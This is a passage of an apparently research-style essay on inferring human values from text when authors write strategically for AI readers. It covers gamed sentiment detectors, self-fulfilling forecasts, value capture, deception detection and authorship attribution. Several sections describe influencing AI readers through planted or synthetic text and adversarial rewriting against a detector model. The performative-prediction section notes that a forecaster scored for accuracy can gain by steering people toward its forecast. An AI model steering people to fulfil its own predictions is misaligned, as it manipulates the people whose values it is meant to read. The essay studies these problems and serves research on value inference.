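*More Than Human* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. More AI-generated language was associated with larger share-price responses to earnings, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The AI-generated language was more positive, but managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used less of it. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was less clear or less consistent in tone.

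Both results may be right. A model may remove the specific details that a risk section depends on, but improve the explanations that a manager gives on an earnings call. However, both studies relied on detectors of AI-generated language and applied them to years before ChatGPT existed. The 38% increase covers a period when few companies can have been drafting with such models, so the detector was probably also flagging ordinary human boilerplate. If so, the sections it flags heavily will tend to be standardised whoever wrote them. Similarly, a detector used on earnings calls might partly be picking out managers who had prepared well.

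The accounting professor Keren Bar-Hava tried to measure writing for machines more directly. In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), she had ChatGPT and Gemini score managers' discussions of results at 20 large companies from 2021 to 2024, 80 texts in all. Scores for machine-oriented style rose steadily, but the signs of that style included structured formatting, consistent tone and impersonal language, which good editing could also produce. Bar-Hava also reports that companies in poor financial health scored higher for possible manipulation. But one sign of manipulation was upbeat language despite poor results, which only a company with poor results can show. The two models mostly agreed, but both could have made the same mistake.

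Companies can also respond to AI readers by disclosing less. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu modelled investors whose AI tools extract more from company disclosures but sometimes invent information. The invented information makes it harder for investors to tell when a company has stayed silent. Companies also gain less from disclosing, because investors discount the tools' output. The model therefore predicts that more companies will withhold information as investors rely more on AI, and evidence from after ChatGPT's launch was consistent with this. A researcher who looked only for exaggeration in published text would miss this withholding.

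### Why some authors adapt more than others

Companies know every word on a word list, can find a synonym in seconds, and may raise their share price with a good score. The threat of a lawsuit is then one of the few things that keep their wording accurate. Companies can also test drafts on a program like BERT, which has no list of words to avoid but which Google made publicly available. They can see which sentences lower the score and rewrite them. Press reports suggest that some investor-relations departments already test drafts with algorithms. A manager's voice is probably harder to change than a sentence, because she has to control it while answering questions.

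School essays, web pages and job applications vary in the same respects. A pupil whose essay is marked by a program may care a great deal about the grade but have only a rough idea of how the program works. But she has little reason to stick to the facts if the essay's claims have no consequences outside the exam. The owner of a web page can change a few words, watch whether the page rises in the search results, and try again. She can learn a good deal about the ranking rule this way, even if the search company keeps it secret. A job applicant may get only one attempt and never learn why she failed, and she might have to defend her claims at an interview.

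This suggests that web pages adapt most closely to the machine that ranks them, because their owners get the most practice. People who write about their values are now more like job applicants, since they seldom find out what an AI system concluded from their text. That would change if they could show a draft to a similar system, ask what the draft suggests about its author, and revise it until they liked the answer.

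### From company reports to human values

Companies changed the features of their texts that a program scored and left similar features alone. Authors who know how an AI system infers values would probably be just as selective. If the system counted expressions of anger about privacy, for example, those expressions might become unreliable while the rest of a diary stayed natural. The companies' responses also varied with what they stood to gain and lose, so anyone inferring values from texts should not assume that all authors adjust their writing equally.

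The size of the change, a reassuring one word per thousand, is a less reliable guide to how much people would distort writing about values. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, but nobody can sue a diarist for claiming to care more about privacy than she does. This suggests that people writing about values would distort more than companies do. They may also have less reason to distort, because a company benefits directly from a better score on its own report, while one diarist hardly affects a conclusion about humanity. An organised campaign might have the company's incentives without its legal risks.

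Researchers could also check company reports against later events. Zheng and colleagues could use earnings and fraud to test which negative words still meant something. No similar record later shows how much a person who wrote about privacy really cared about it. An AI system might detect that people were using a phrase more often without ever finding out whether it still meant the same thing.

Hardly any company wants to look worse than it is, so an investor who suspects that a report is distorted knows the truth is probably worse than the report suggests. She can also check whether the company is about to sell shares or works in an industry with many lawsuits, and discount its optimism accordingly. Distortion is harder to correct for in writing about values, because the writers want many different things. A trawler owner and a conservationist will exaggerate in opposite directions about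 a fishing quota, and an anonymous post may not reveal which of them wrote it. Some people will also understate what they care about, perhaps because they don't want to seem difficult. A reader who finds a mild complaint about privacy therefore can't tell whether the writer cares more or less than the complaint suggests.

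## Can a reading of human values change the values it reads?

What people write about their values, and what others conclude from it, may change the values themselves. By contrast, companies that avoided the word "restatement" in their reports did not change what had happened to the accounts.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He thought it perpetuated a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along.

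Merton's main example was American trade unions that excluded black workers in the belief that they were natural strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them and often took those that employers offered during strikes. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, since it had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit black members. He gave no figures for this, but his method is useful because it tests whether a belief produced a fact by looking at what happens when people give up the belief.

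Predictions can also defeat themselves. In *Reflexive Predictions*, Roger Buck (1963) discussed an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome, whether toward the forecast or away from it. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper*, Grünbaum (1963) explained that Buck's account relies on a tacit distinction between normal conditions and conditions that the prediction has disturbed. For wheat, normal conditions are whatever farmers would have planted without the forecast, but they are much harder to identify for values, which are never free of other people's influence.

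By the 1970s most philosophers of science had decided that reflexive predictions posed only minor or avoidable problems. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) argues that they decided this too soon because they had defined reflexive predictions too narrowly.

### A published figure that comes true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable public forecasts of the economy were impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect in advance.

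Suppose an AI system reads a country's writing and reports how many people rank liberty above equality. If it published nothing, the figure would be 52%. But some people like to agree with the majority, so each percentage point that the system publishes above 50 adds 0.4 points to the true figure. If $p$ is the published percentage, the result is

$$R(p) = 52 + 0.4\,(p - 50)$$

| Published | Share who then rank liberty first |
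|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% |
| 52% | 52.8% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 60% | 56% |

The forecast of 52% is correct until the system publishes it, because publishing it changes the result. If the system publishes 53.3% instead, the result is 53.3% and the forecast is correct.

The general proof can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the published figure on the horizontal axis and the resulting figure on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two figures are equal. The curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

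In this example, a system could also reach the right figure by trial and error, since publishing 52.8 next would produce 53.1, and so on up to 53.3. Buck thought the theorem depended on such a series of corrections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. If people were contrarians, and each published point above 50 took 1.5 points away from liberty, then publishing 52 would produce 49, and publishing 49 would produce 53.5. The corrections would swing ever more widely, even though publishing 50.8 at the outset would still produce 50.8.

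Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find that figure, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct figure. If people gave the system half as much attention, the correct figure would be 52.5% instead of 53.3%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

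### Accurate about which values?

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon were defending the possibility of social science, and for that purpose a forecast that comes true is a success. Such a forecast is less satisfactory for a developer who wants to know what people value so that an AI system can act on it. The 53.3% figure is accurate for people who have heard it, but it is 1.3 points above 52 because the system published it.

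Checking against new text would not reveal this. The system could survey everybody, with complete honesty on all sides, and still find 53.3%. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* acknowledges that true predictions are hard to fault, especially a streak of them, but argues that some deserve to be faulted. To find the missing 1.3 points, a researcher would have to compare people who had heard the figure with similar people who had not, for instance by releasing it in some towns a year before others. This comparison gets difficult once everyone has access to the same AI systems.

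Shifts as small as 1.3 points can accumulate. Suppose that the effect of each year's publication is permanent, and that the system always publishes the figure that will come true. It would publish 53.3% in the first year, then 55.6%, 59.3%, 65.4% and 75.7%, all of them correct. If 48% had ranked liberty first at the start, the figure would instead have fallen to about 24%. An initial difference of four points, which could easily come from that week's news, would have grown to more than fifty. The example shows that a system can always be accurate and still have a very large effect, although it exaggerates, because real influence probably fades and people have other things to read.

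Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed that using a model's predictions to guide treatment can harm one group of patients and make the model look better as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of one group and 50% of another survive. Doctors see the second group's poorer prospects and give it a gentler treatment that turns out to be worse, so its survival falls to 35%. The model now distinguishes the two groups better than before doctors used it. Similarly, a system might find that young people care slightly less about privacy than their parents. If companies responded by giving young people fewer private settings, they might get used to living without them, and a few years later the gap would be wider and easier to detect.

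### A stable rule and a good one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that a developer might want in a model. A model is stable if retraining it on the data people produce in response to it would leave it unchanged. A model is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data people produce in response to it. Publishing 53.3% is stable, and so is the adjusting reader once it reaches its resting point. They proved that, for suitable measures of error, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's response is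 weak enough. That fits the two cases above, in which corrections settled down among mild conformists and swung out of control among strong contrarians.

One of their examples, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, has the same form as the liberty example and shows how the two goals can require different forecasts. Suppose the developer scores the system on how well the published figure predicts each person's answer, counting liberty as 1 and equality as 0. Publishing 53.3% gives a mean squared error of 0.2489. If the system publishes 60%, only 56% of people rank liberty first, so the figure is four points too high. But the mean squared error falls to 0.2480, the lowest possible, because answers are easier to predict when more people agree.

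The saving here is tiny, but it means that training a system for accuracy can favour a false statement that makes people more alike. The Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* is about the same problem in AI forecasters, and a reader explains in a comment that a forecaster scores points both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways to achieve low error "learning" and "steering". They also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model collects never contradict it.

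A stable model can still predict about as badly as possible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who may choose at random between forecasts can always match outcomes on average, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in people's response. He then described an event whose probability is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No single forecast matches the event's probability, but tossing a coin to choose between 50% and slightly more is right on average. Its mean squared error is 0.25, about the worst that any forecast can do in this case. A forecast of 0% would be slightly wrong, since the event would happen 1% of the time, but its mean squared error would be only about 0.01.

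Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that accuracy becomes "a paradoxical notion" in such cases, and that developers can also train a model to bring about good outcomes. A hospital can do this because it knows it wants patients to live. A developer who wanted a reading of values to improve those values would first have to decide which values people ought to have, which is the decision that reading the corpus was meant to avoid.

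### When people adopt the measure

People may change because of what the system rewards, as well as because they hear its conclusions, so they may change even if it publishes nothing. Campbell's second claim, that using an indicator distorts the process it monitors, then applies to how people work out what they care about. An author who spends years describing her concerns in a form that a machine will detect may become less aware of the concerns that don't fit that form.

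The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls this kind of process value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts basing decisions on that version instead. For example, a man buys a step counter because he wants to be healthy, and ends up pacing his kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps.

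This differs from gaming a measure, because the man isn't trying to deceive anybody. A reader's comment under the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* applies Nguyen's idea to schools, where people stop caring about all of a pupil's learning and start caring about grades. The post recommends targeting what you want instead of a proxy for it, as central banks did when they began to target inflation itself. Value capture makes that remedy hard to apply. Once the man sincerely cares about his step count, the count is an excellent measure of something he values, and a system that checked it against his sincere wishes would find nothing wrong.

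Nguyen relies on argument and examples rather than measurement. Some of his best evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who interviewed people about the rankings of American law schools. Applicants once had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, but after the rankings appeared, many assumed they wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them. Such interviews can show that capture happens, but not how often, or how many applicants would have chosen on prestige anyway.

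The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process that can continue indefinitely. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), he argued that people who learn how experts classify them may change in response, so the experts have to revise the classification, and people then respond to the revision. His favourite example was multiple personality. In *Making Up People* (2006), he wrote that patients had two or three personalities around 1970, and an average of 17 within a decade. Some of this increase may have come from therapists learning to look for more personalities, without any change in the patients. It is hard to tell how much, because therapists who looked for more personalities also showed patients what to expect.

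An AI system that sorted people by their values could set off the same process. Someone who learns that it classifies her as "privacy-minded" may come to see herself that way, join others who share the label, and adopt their views on encryption and school cameras, even if she had no opinion on either before. The system would then find a surprisingly coherent set of views among privacy-minded people, which its own label had helped create.

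### Coming to believe what one writes

Strategic writing might change an author's values even if no one tells her what the system concluded. In the classic experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith gave students an hour of very dull tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so those students reduced their discomfort by coming to believe it.

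Each group had only 20 students, and the theory has since had a serious setback. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They asked one group to write an essay against their own view and stressed that they were free to refuse. A second group got the same task without that emphasis, and a third wrote on a neutral subject. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose to argue against themselves will change their minds most, but the researchers found no significant difference between the first two groups.

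People who had argued against their own view did move towards the position in their essay, compared with those who wrote on the neutral subject. This is the comparison that matters for a corpus, because it concerns what writing does to an author, whatever the reason. It is also the easier of the two to explain away, because the participants gave their opinions soon after writing, when they might have wanted to seem consistent or still had the arguments fresh in mind.

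Better evidence on that point comes from debating competitions, which assign people to sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and became more confident that it was the stronger one. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the researchers offered ten times as much money for accurate answers. Beliefs about facts are not values, and none of these experiments followed people for years. A campaigner who writes for an AI system every week would argue her side far more often than a student who writes one essay, though she has probably chosen a side she already believes in.

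A writing assistant may supply some of an author's words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their text and in a survey afterwards. If the same company supplied both the assistant and the system that reads the results, that system would partly be reading opinions the company's own assistant had suggested, and some of the writers would by then sincerely hold them.

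### What people stop writing

People who feel watched may also avoid a subject altogether. For its report *Chilling Effects*, PEN America (2013) surveyed just over 520 American writers a few months after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the National Security Agency's surveillance. Because of surveillance, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic, and 28% said they had cut back on or avoided social media. The responses are self-reported and come from members of an organisation that campaigns for free expression, and writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

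Records of behaviour avoid that problem. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Visits dropped abruptly after the revelations of June 2013, and a rising trend became a falling one. But the study measured reading, and other events could have affected interest in terrorism at the same time. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, ran an experiment on speaking out. She reminded some of her 255 participants about government monitoring before asking whether they would comment on a news story about American air strikes. The reminder's effect depended on whether people thought others disagreed with them and whether they regarded the surveillance as justified.

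A sense of being watched does not always change behaviour. Psychologists had reported that a picture of eyes made people more generous, but two meta-analyses by Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) found no effect on average. Fear of a security service is stronger than any unease a picture causes, and fear of an AI system that tries to learn what people value could fall anywhere between the two.

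When people stop writing about their values, they can change other people's values as well as hide their own, because people judge what is normal from what they see others write. In the earlier example, 52% of the country would rank liberty first. If a tenth of those who prefer equality stop writing about it, liberty's share of the remaining authors is 54.6%. If the system publishes that figure, the share who really rank liberty first rises to 53.8%, because some of the silent authors' neighbours change their minds.

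### What would make the influence a corruption?

A good reply to this is that people have always formed their values partly by writing for an audience. A child whose parents make her write thank-you letters may feel no gratitude at first and learn it by having to express it. People have kept diaries for God or their children to read. Hardly anyone thinks these readers corrupted the values they encouraged, so it isn't obvious why an AI reader would.

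The reply rules out defining a corrupt value as one its holder would not have had without the reader. Under that definition, the thank-you letters would count as corrupting. The definition also requires something like Buck's normal conditions, which don't exist for values, because a girl without that audience would have had another.

Another possible test is whether people would accept the change if they understood how it came about. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar test to Fred's hatred. The man with the step counter may be embarrassed to learn why he is pacing the kitchen, while the grown woman is probably glad about the letters. But she judges with the values the letters gave her. Asking people in advance has the opposite problem, because at sixteen most of us would have rejected much of what we now care about. A change that people reject both beforehand and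 afterwards is a fairly clear case of corruption. When the two answers differ, the test doesn't settle the question, and a system with enough influence over its readers could usually get their approval afterwards.

A more workable test is what the influence responds to. A friend who receives an angry letter about privacy can ask what happened, disagree, or point out that the sister had a reason to worry. If the writer then changes her mind, the change has something to do with privacy. A system that counts expressions of anger rewards them whether or not there was anything to be angry about, so it pulls authors towards whatever it can detect. We can apply this test without knowing what people would have valued if left alone. It also explains why the number of readers matters. Friends, priests and editors want different things, and an author who finds one of them stifling can write for another,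 but a single system that everyone writes for would pull every author in the same direction.

Some influence would pass all of these tests except the one that the thank-you letters rule out. Suppose a system correctly reports that most people would go to some trouble to help a stranger. Readers are surprised and encouraged, and they become more willing to do so themselves. They may have good reasons for the change and be glad of it for the rest of their lives. A developer would still be wrong to cite the resulting higher figure as evidence of what people had wanted before the report.

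## Could a very capable AI system see through strategic writing?

Strategic writing does little harm to a reader that can recognise it. In most of the examples so far, the reader had no information about each author beyond one text, but a very capable AI system might have much more.

Suppose a woman posts an angry essay about privacy because she expects an AI system to read it. The system could compare the essay with what she wrote ten years earlier, when she had no such expectation, and with what she writes to people who know her well. The comparison should show whether she complains about privacy only where a machine is likely to notice. The system could also find out what she stands to gain, perhaps from a website where she sells safes, and it might notice that the essay sounds contrived. Because she can't change the letters she has already sent, she would have to keep up the pretence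 with everyone for years to deceive the system.

In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern argues that in 2024 models could already recognise attempts to manipulate them. People had tried presenting science fiction as a description of a real AI, or asking a model to continue an imaginary paper from 2040 that proved AI was safe. They usually got poor science fiction back. Gwern attributes this to the fact that a self-fulfilling prophecy works only on those who believe it, and the models could infer it wasn't 2040. He warns manipulators that "you already are not good enough at writing to fool them", and that any trick that does work won't last.

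Gwern calls his essay speculation. A false date is easy to spot, but an essay that overstates its author's concern for privacy may contain nothing implausible. Gwern also allows that serious research might produce strategic text that works, and the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used did change how models behaved.

### Knowing who wrote what

The system can compare a woman's essay with her other writing only if it knows which other texts are hers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had 3,342 reviewers, so guessing would almost never have worked.

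The same model identified the username behind 31% of recent comments on Reddit. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for people who had not posted there. Such a model may therefore identify a trawler owner who posts anonymously about a fishing quota if the owner argues online every day, but probably not if the owner has never posted before.

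Models can also infer things that authors haven't disclosed. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that both models it tested could reliably identify people's political alignment, even from discussions that weren't explicitly about politics. But such inferences can rest on stereotypes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match three short texts to three real people of known age and gender. Most confidently misattributed the one text that a young person had written in a formal style. The study was small and that item was designed to mislead, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it suggests an author could mislead a model about who she is by changing her style.

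### Knowing who means it

The evidence on detecting insincerity is much weaker. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 automated lie detectors that worked from text. On average, they were right 74.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and unaided people do little better. Small language models trained for the task beat simpler statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points, while large ones, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse than those methods. Detectors were about 4.7 points less accurate on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

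The 74.4% figure may overstate how well the detectors work. Only 12% of the research reports used statements that could be fully verified. A quarter used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a detector could succeed by telling the two sources apart. On the other hand, the search for studies ended in March 2025, so it leaves out the strongest current models.

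A later test gives little sign that newer models do better without special training. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge 700 statements, about half of them lies. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people typically are.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can detect strategic writing. The researchers asked people to argue for a claim and recorded whether each person believed it. One participant argued that camels store water in their humps, without believing it, and called the idea that humps contain fat a common misconception. A language model found no deception and said the writer had corrected a misconception. The best prompts generally scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on a measure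 where guessing scores about 0.50, and larger models hardly improved on this. The largest models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available.

Detectors did better on a collection of real and pretended opinions about subjects such as euthanasia, where a model trained for the task scored close to 0.8. This is encouraging because the opinions concern questions of value, but Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the model relied on regularities in how the collection was put together.

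Even a mediocre detector can help. In the diary example, the furious entry's likelihood ratio fell from 10 to 2.4 when 10% of each group wrote it regardless. Suppose the reader discards every entry a detector flags, and the detector is equally accurate on honest and strategic entries.

| Detector's accuracy | Likelihood ratio of the remaining entries |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.4 |
| 54.6% | 2.6 |
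| 74.4% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

Filtering with a detector that is 74.4% accurate leaves noticeably better evidence, though it also discards a quarter of the honest entries. At 54.6% accuracy, the detector is hardly worth using.

Markowitz and Levine gave their models texts by strangers, without the writers' other work or any information about their motives, and so did Velutharambath and colleagues. A system with both might do much better. But more information about what a writer does cannot settle every question about what she values.

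### Two authors, one essay

Clara and David publish identical essays arguing that nobody should read another person's letters. Clara believes this, while David doesn't care about privacy but sells safes. A reader that has only the essays can't tell which author is sincere, however intelligent it is, because the texts don't differ.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a version of this problem remains even if the reader knows everything that a person would do. They describe a person by her values, $R$, and her planner, $p$, which is the procedure by which she turns values into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy, $\pi$, which is what she would do in every situation:

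$$p(R) = \pi$$

The reader knows $\pi$ and wants $R$. But any values at all are compatible with $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores them and produces $\pi$ regardless. For the essay, the possibilities include these:

| What the author values | How the author decides what to write |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Writes what she thinks |
| Selling safes | Writes whatever will sell safes |
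| An end to privacy | Always does the opposite of what would serve her aims |
| Writing exactly this essay | Does whatever she most wants at that moment |
| Nothing | Writes this essay whatever she values |

The first row is Clara and the second is David. The other three look absurd, and a sensible reader would presumably reject them in favour of something simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity doesn't have this effect. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Given such a program for Clara, one can reverse her values and also reverse how the planner uses them. The two changes cancel out:

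$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The new program describes someone who wants an end to privacy and always acts against her own aims. It predicts exactly what Clara does and is barely longer than the original. The description of a person who values nothing is simpler than any realistic account of Clara, which has to describe her values and biases as well as reproduce her behaviour.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true account of Clara is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account won't be the shortest in a reasonable language, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable", so this part of their argument is less rigorous than the proof that any values are compatible with $\pi$.

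### What would separate them

Clara and David are a fairly easy case because they would behave differently from each other in other situations. If David's company switched to selling surveillance cameras, his next essay would probably praise cameras. He may leave his diary on the kitchen table, while Clara may have objected to people reading her letters long before an AI system could read her essay. Some kinds of text are also harder to fake than an essay. The reader still has to assume that people are reasonably good at pursuing what they want and that they are more candid with people who can't reward them, but hardly anyone would object to these assumptions here.

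Suppose two people write that everyone should give away a tenth of their income, but both give 2%. One wants to give more but lacks the resolve. The other is content with 2% and enjoys writing high-minded essays. They might act alike in every situation, including when nobody is watching. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would treat them differently, since only the first aspires to be more generous. To tell them apart, an AI system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, for example that people's regret is a sign that they acted against their values. Observation alone can't show that this assumption is correct.

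Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many normative assumptions. A language model has probably absorbed many of these from human writing, so it is unlikely to decide that Clara secretly wants an end to privacy. In practice, these assumptions work well for ruling out the most absurd interpretations, but they help less where people disagree, such as over whether a smoker who says he wants to quit really wants to.

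Strategic authors can also try to influence how the system interprets other people's writing. A tobacco company could publish essays arguing that smokers only say they want to quit out of politeness. A system that adopted this view would misread smokers who sincerely say they want to quit, even if it saw through everything the company wrote about itself.

Markowitz and Levine show how much a reader's assumptions can matter when a text doesn't settle the question. They gave the models seven theories of lying. Depending on the theory, the models judged from 32% to 88% of the statements to be true, although their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. The theories mostly changed the models' willingness to believe people, even though researchers could check these statements, unlike the two donors' values, against other evidence.

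### Authors who expect a careful reader

The lie-detection tests mostly used people who weren't trying to beat a particular detector, but writers who know about a detector can adapt to it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small language model trained to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. People and a larger language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote stories to change the detector's verdict without changing what the stories meant. They had up to ten attempts, and after each one they saw the verdict and the detector's confidence in it.

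| Task | Success rate, people | Success rate, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The detector had at first classified all these stories correctly and with high confidence. Pfründer and colleagues think that Llama succeeded by making general changes that the detector associated with truth, whereas people deliberately used signs of lying. Strategic authors usually need only to make their text look truthful. If 90.6% of the strategic diary entries got past a detector that wrongly discarded 22% of the honest ones, the likelihood ratio of the remaining entries would be 2.2, and the reader would be slightly better off with no detector.

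Using a language model also leaves traces. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 written by humans. But many honest people draft with language models, so knowing that a model wrote the prose doesn't help much in judging whether the author means it.

Authors can also use models to disguise their style. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote a set of private peer reviews, two models' success rate at naming the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. The disguise worked much less well for short stories, and familiar authors remained easier to identify.

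Imitating other people may do more damage. Given only a username and a forum, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users. Desai and colleagues asked the same model who had written them. For users whom the model knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real user 45% of the time. A different model might not have made this mistake. If it did, though, a campaigner could plant opinions that the system would attribute to someone else.

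### Does the reader pull ahead?

Better models help developers detect strategic writing, but once those models are released, authors can use them to test their drafts. A developer may have a temporary lead if it keeps its best system private.

It also has a more lasting advantage because a published text stays the same while models improve. Someone who writes strategically in 2026 also has to deceive the systems of 2036, and she can't know what they will notice. This is the best reason to believe Gwern's warning that tricks won't last. A better reader might find contrived details, inconsistencies and borrowed phrases in an old text. Better reading won't help with Clara's and David's essays, though, because they will still be identical to each other in 2036. Scott Alexander raises a related doubt in *Writing For The AIs*, asking whether even a superintelligence could reconstruct him from his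 writing, given how many people share similar styles and opinions.

Authors who died before anyone expected AI readers can't adapt to them, so every improvement in how well a system reads their work is a gain. A better system might notice that a merchant wrote warmly to his creditors but coldly about them to his brother. He was writing strategically too, but for his creditors, and had no reason to hide it from a machine. The system still can't question him or watch what he does next, so if his surviving letters fit two accounts of what he valued, it may never be able to tell which is right.

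An AI system can gather new evidence about living authors, but they can adapt to how it does so. It can also compare their new writing with what many of them wrote before they knew AI systems would read it. This advantage will shrink over time. Someone who was fifty when chatbots became popular may have left decades of such writing, while someone born in 2020 may leave hardly any. The comparison is also limited because people change their minds. A man who ignored privacy in 2010 and writes passionately about it now may be trying to influence an AI, or he may have started to care about privacy after his identity was stolen in 2019.

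### What the attempt gives away

A reader that detects strategic writing can still learn from it. David's essay is poor evidence that he values privacy, but good evidence that he wants to sell safes. A woman who wants stricter privacy rules might invent a quarrel about her letters in a diary entry. A lie detector would be right to flag the entry, but a reader that discarded it would lose evidence that she wants those rules.

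Strategic writing most directly shows which conclusion the author expects to benefit her. To learn what she values, the reader also has to know what she thinks will follow from that conclusion. Suppose someone praises surveillance cameras in an essay meant to influence an AI system. She may want more cameras, or she may hate them and fear that the system reports critics to the police. In the second case, her essay shows only that she wants to stay out of trouble, and a reader that assumed she was campaigning for cameras would infer the opposite of what she wants.

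Much of what the reader could learn this way is also unsurprising. Most people want money, safety and a good reputation, so finding that they write with these in mind adds little. The reader learns more when someone wants an AI to think well of her even though she expects no consequences. If she exaggerates her generosity in that case, the exaggeration may reflect one of the aspirations that matter to CEV.

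If authors learned that the system treated attempts to influence it as a sign of strong feeling, they would have a reason to make those attempts more obvious. David could hire fifty people to write essays about privacy that were obviously meant to sway an AI, and the system would count all fifty as having strong feelings about privacy.

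## Which kinds of text keep their value as evidence?

The fifty essays that David pays for would be poor evidence of how much people value privacy, but his order book might be good evidence. He notes in it who bought a safe, what they paid and whether they asked for delivery in an unmarked van. He keeps the book to run his business, which makes it by-product text, meaning text that someone writes for a practical purpose rather than to tell anyone what they value. Historians, lawyers and social scientists often depend on witnesses with something to gain, and they have learned to look for this kind of evidence and to recognise how it can mislead them.

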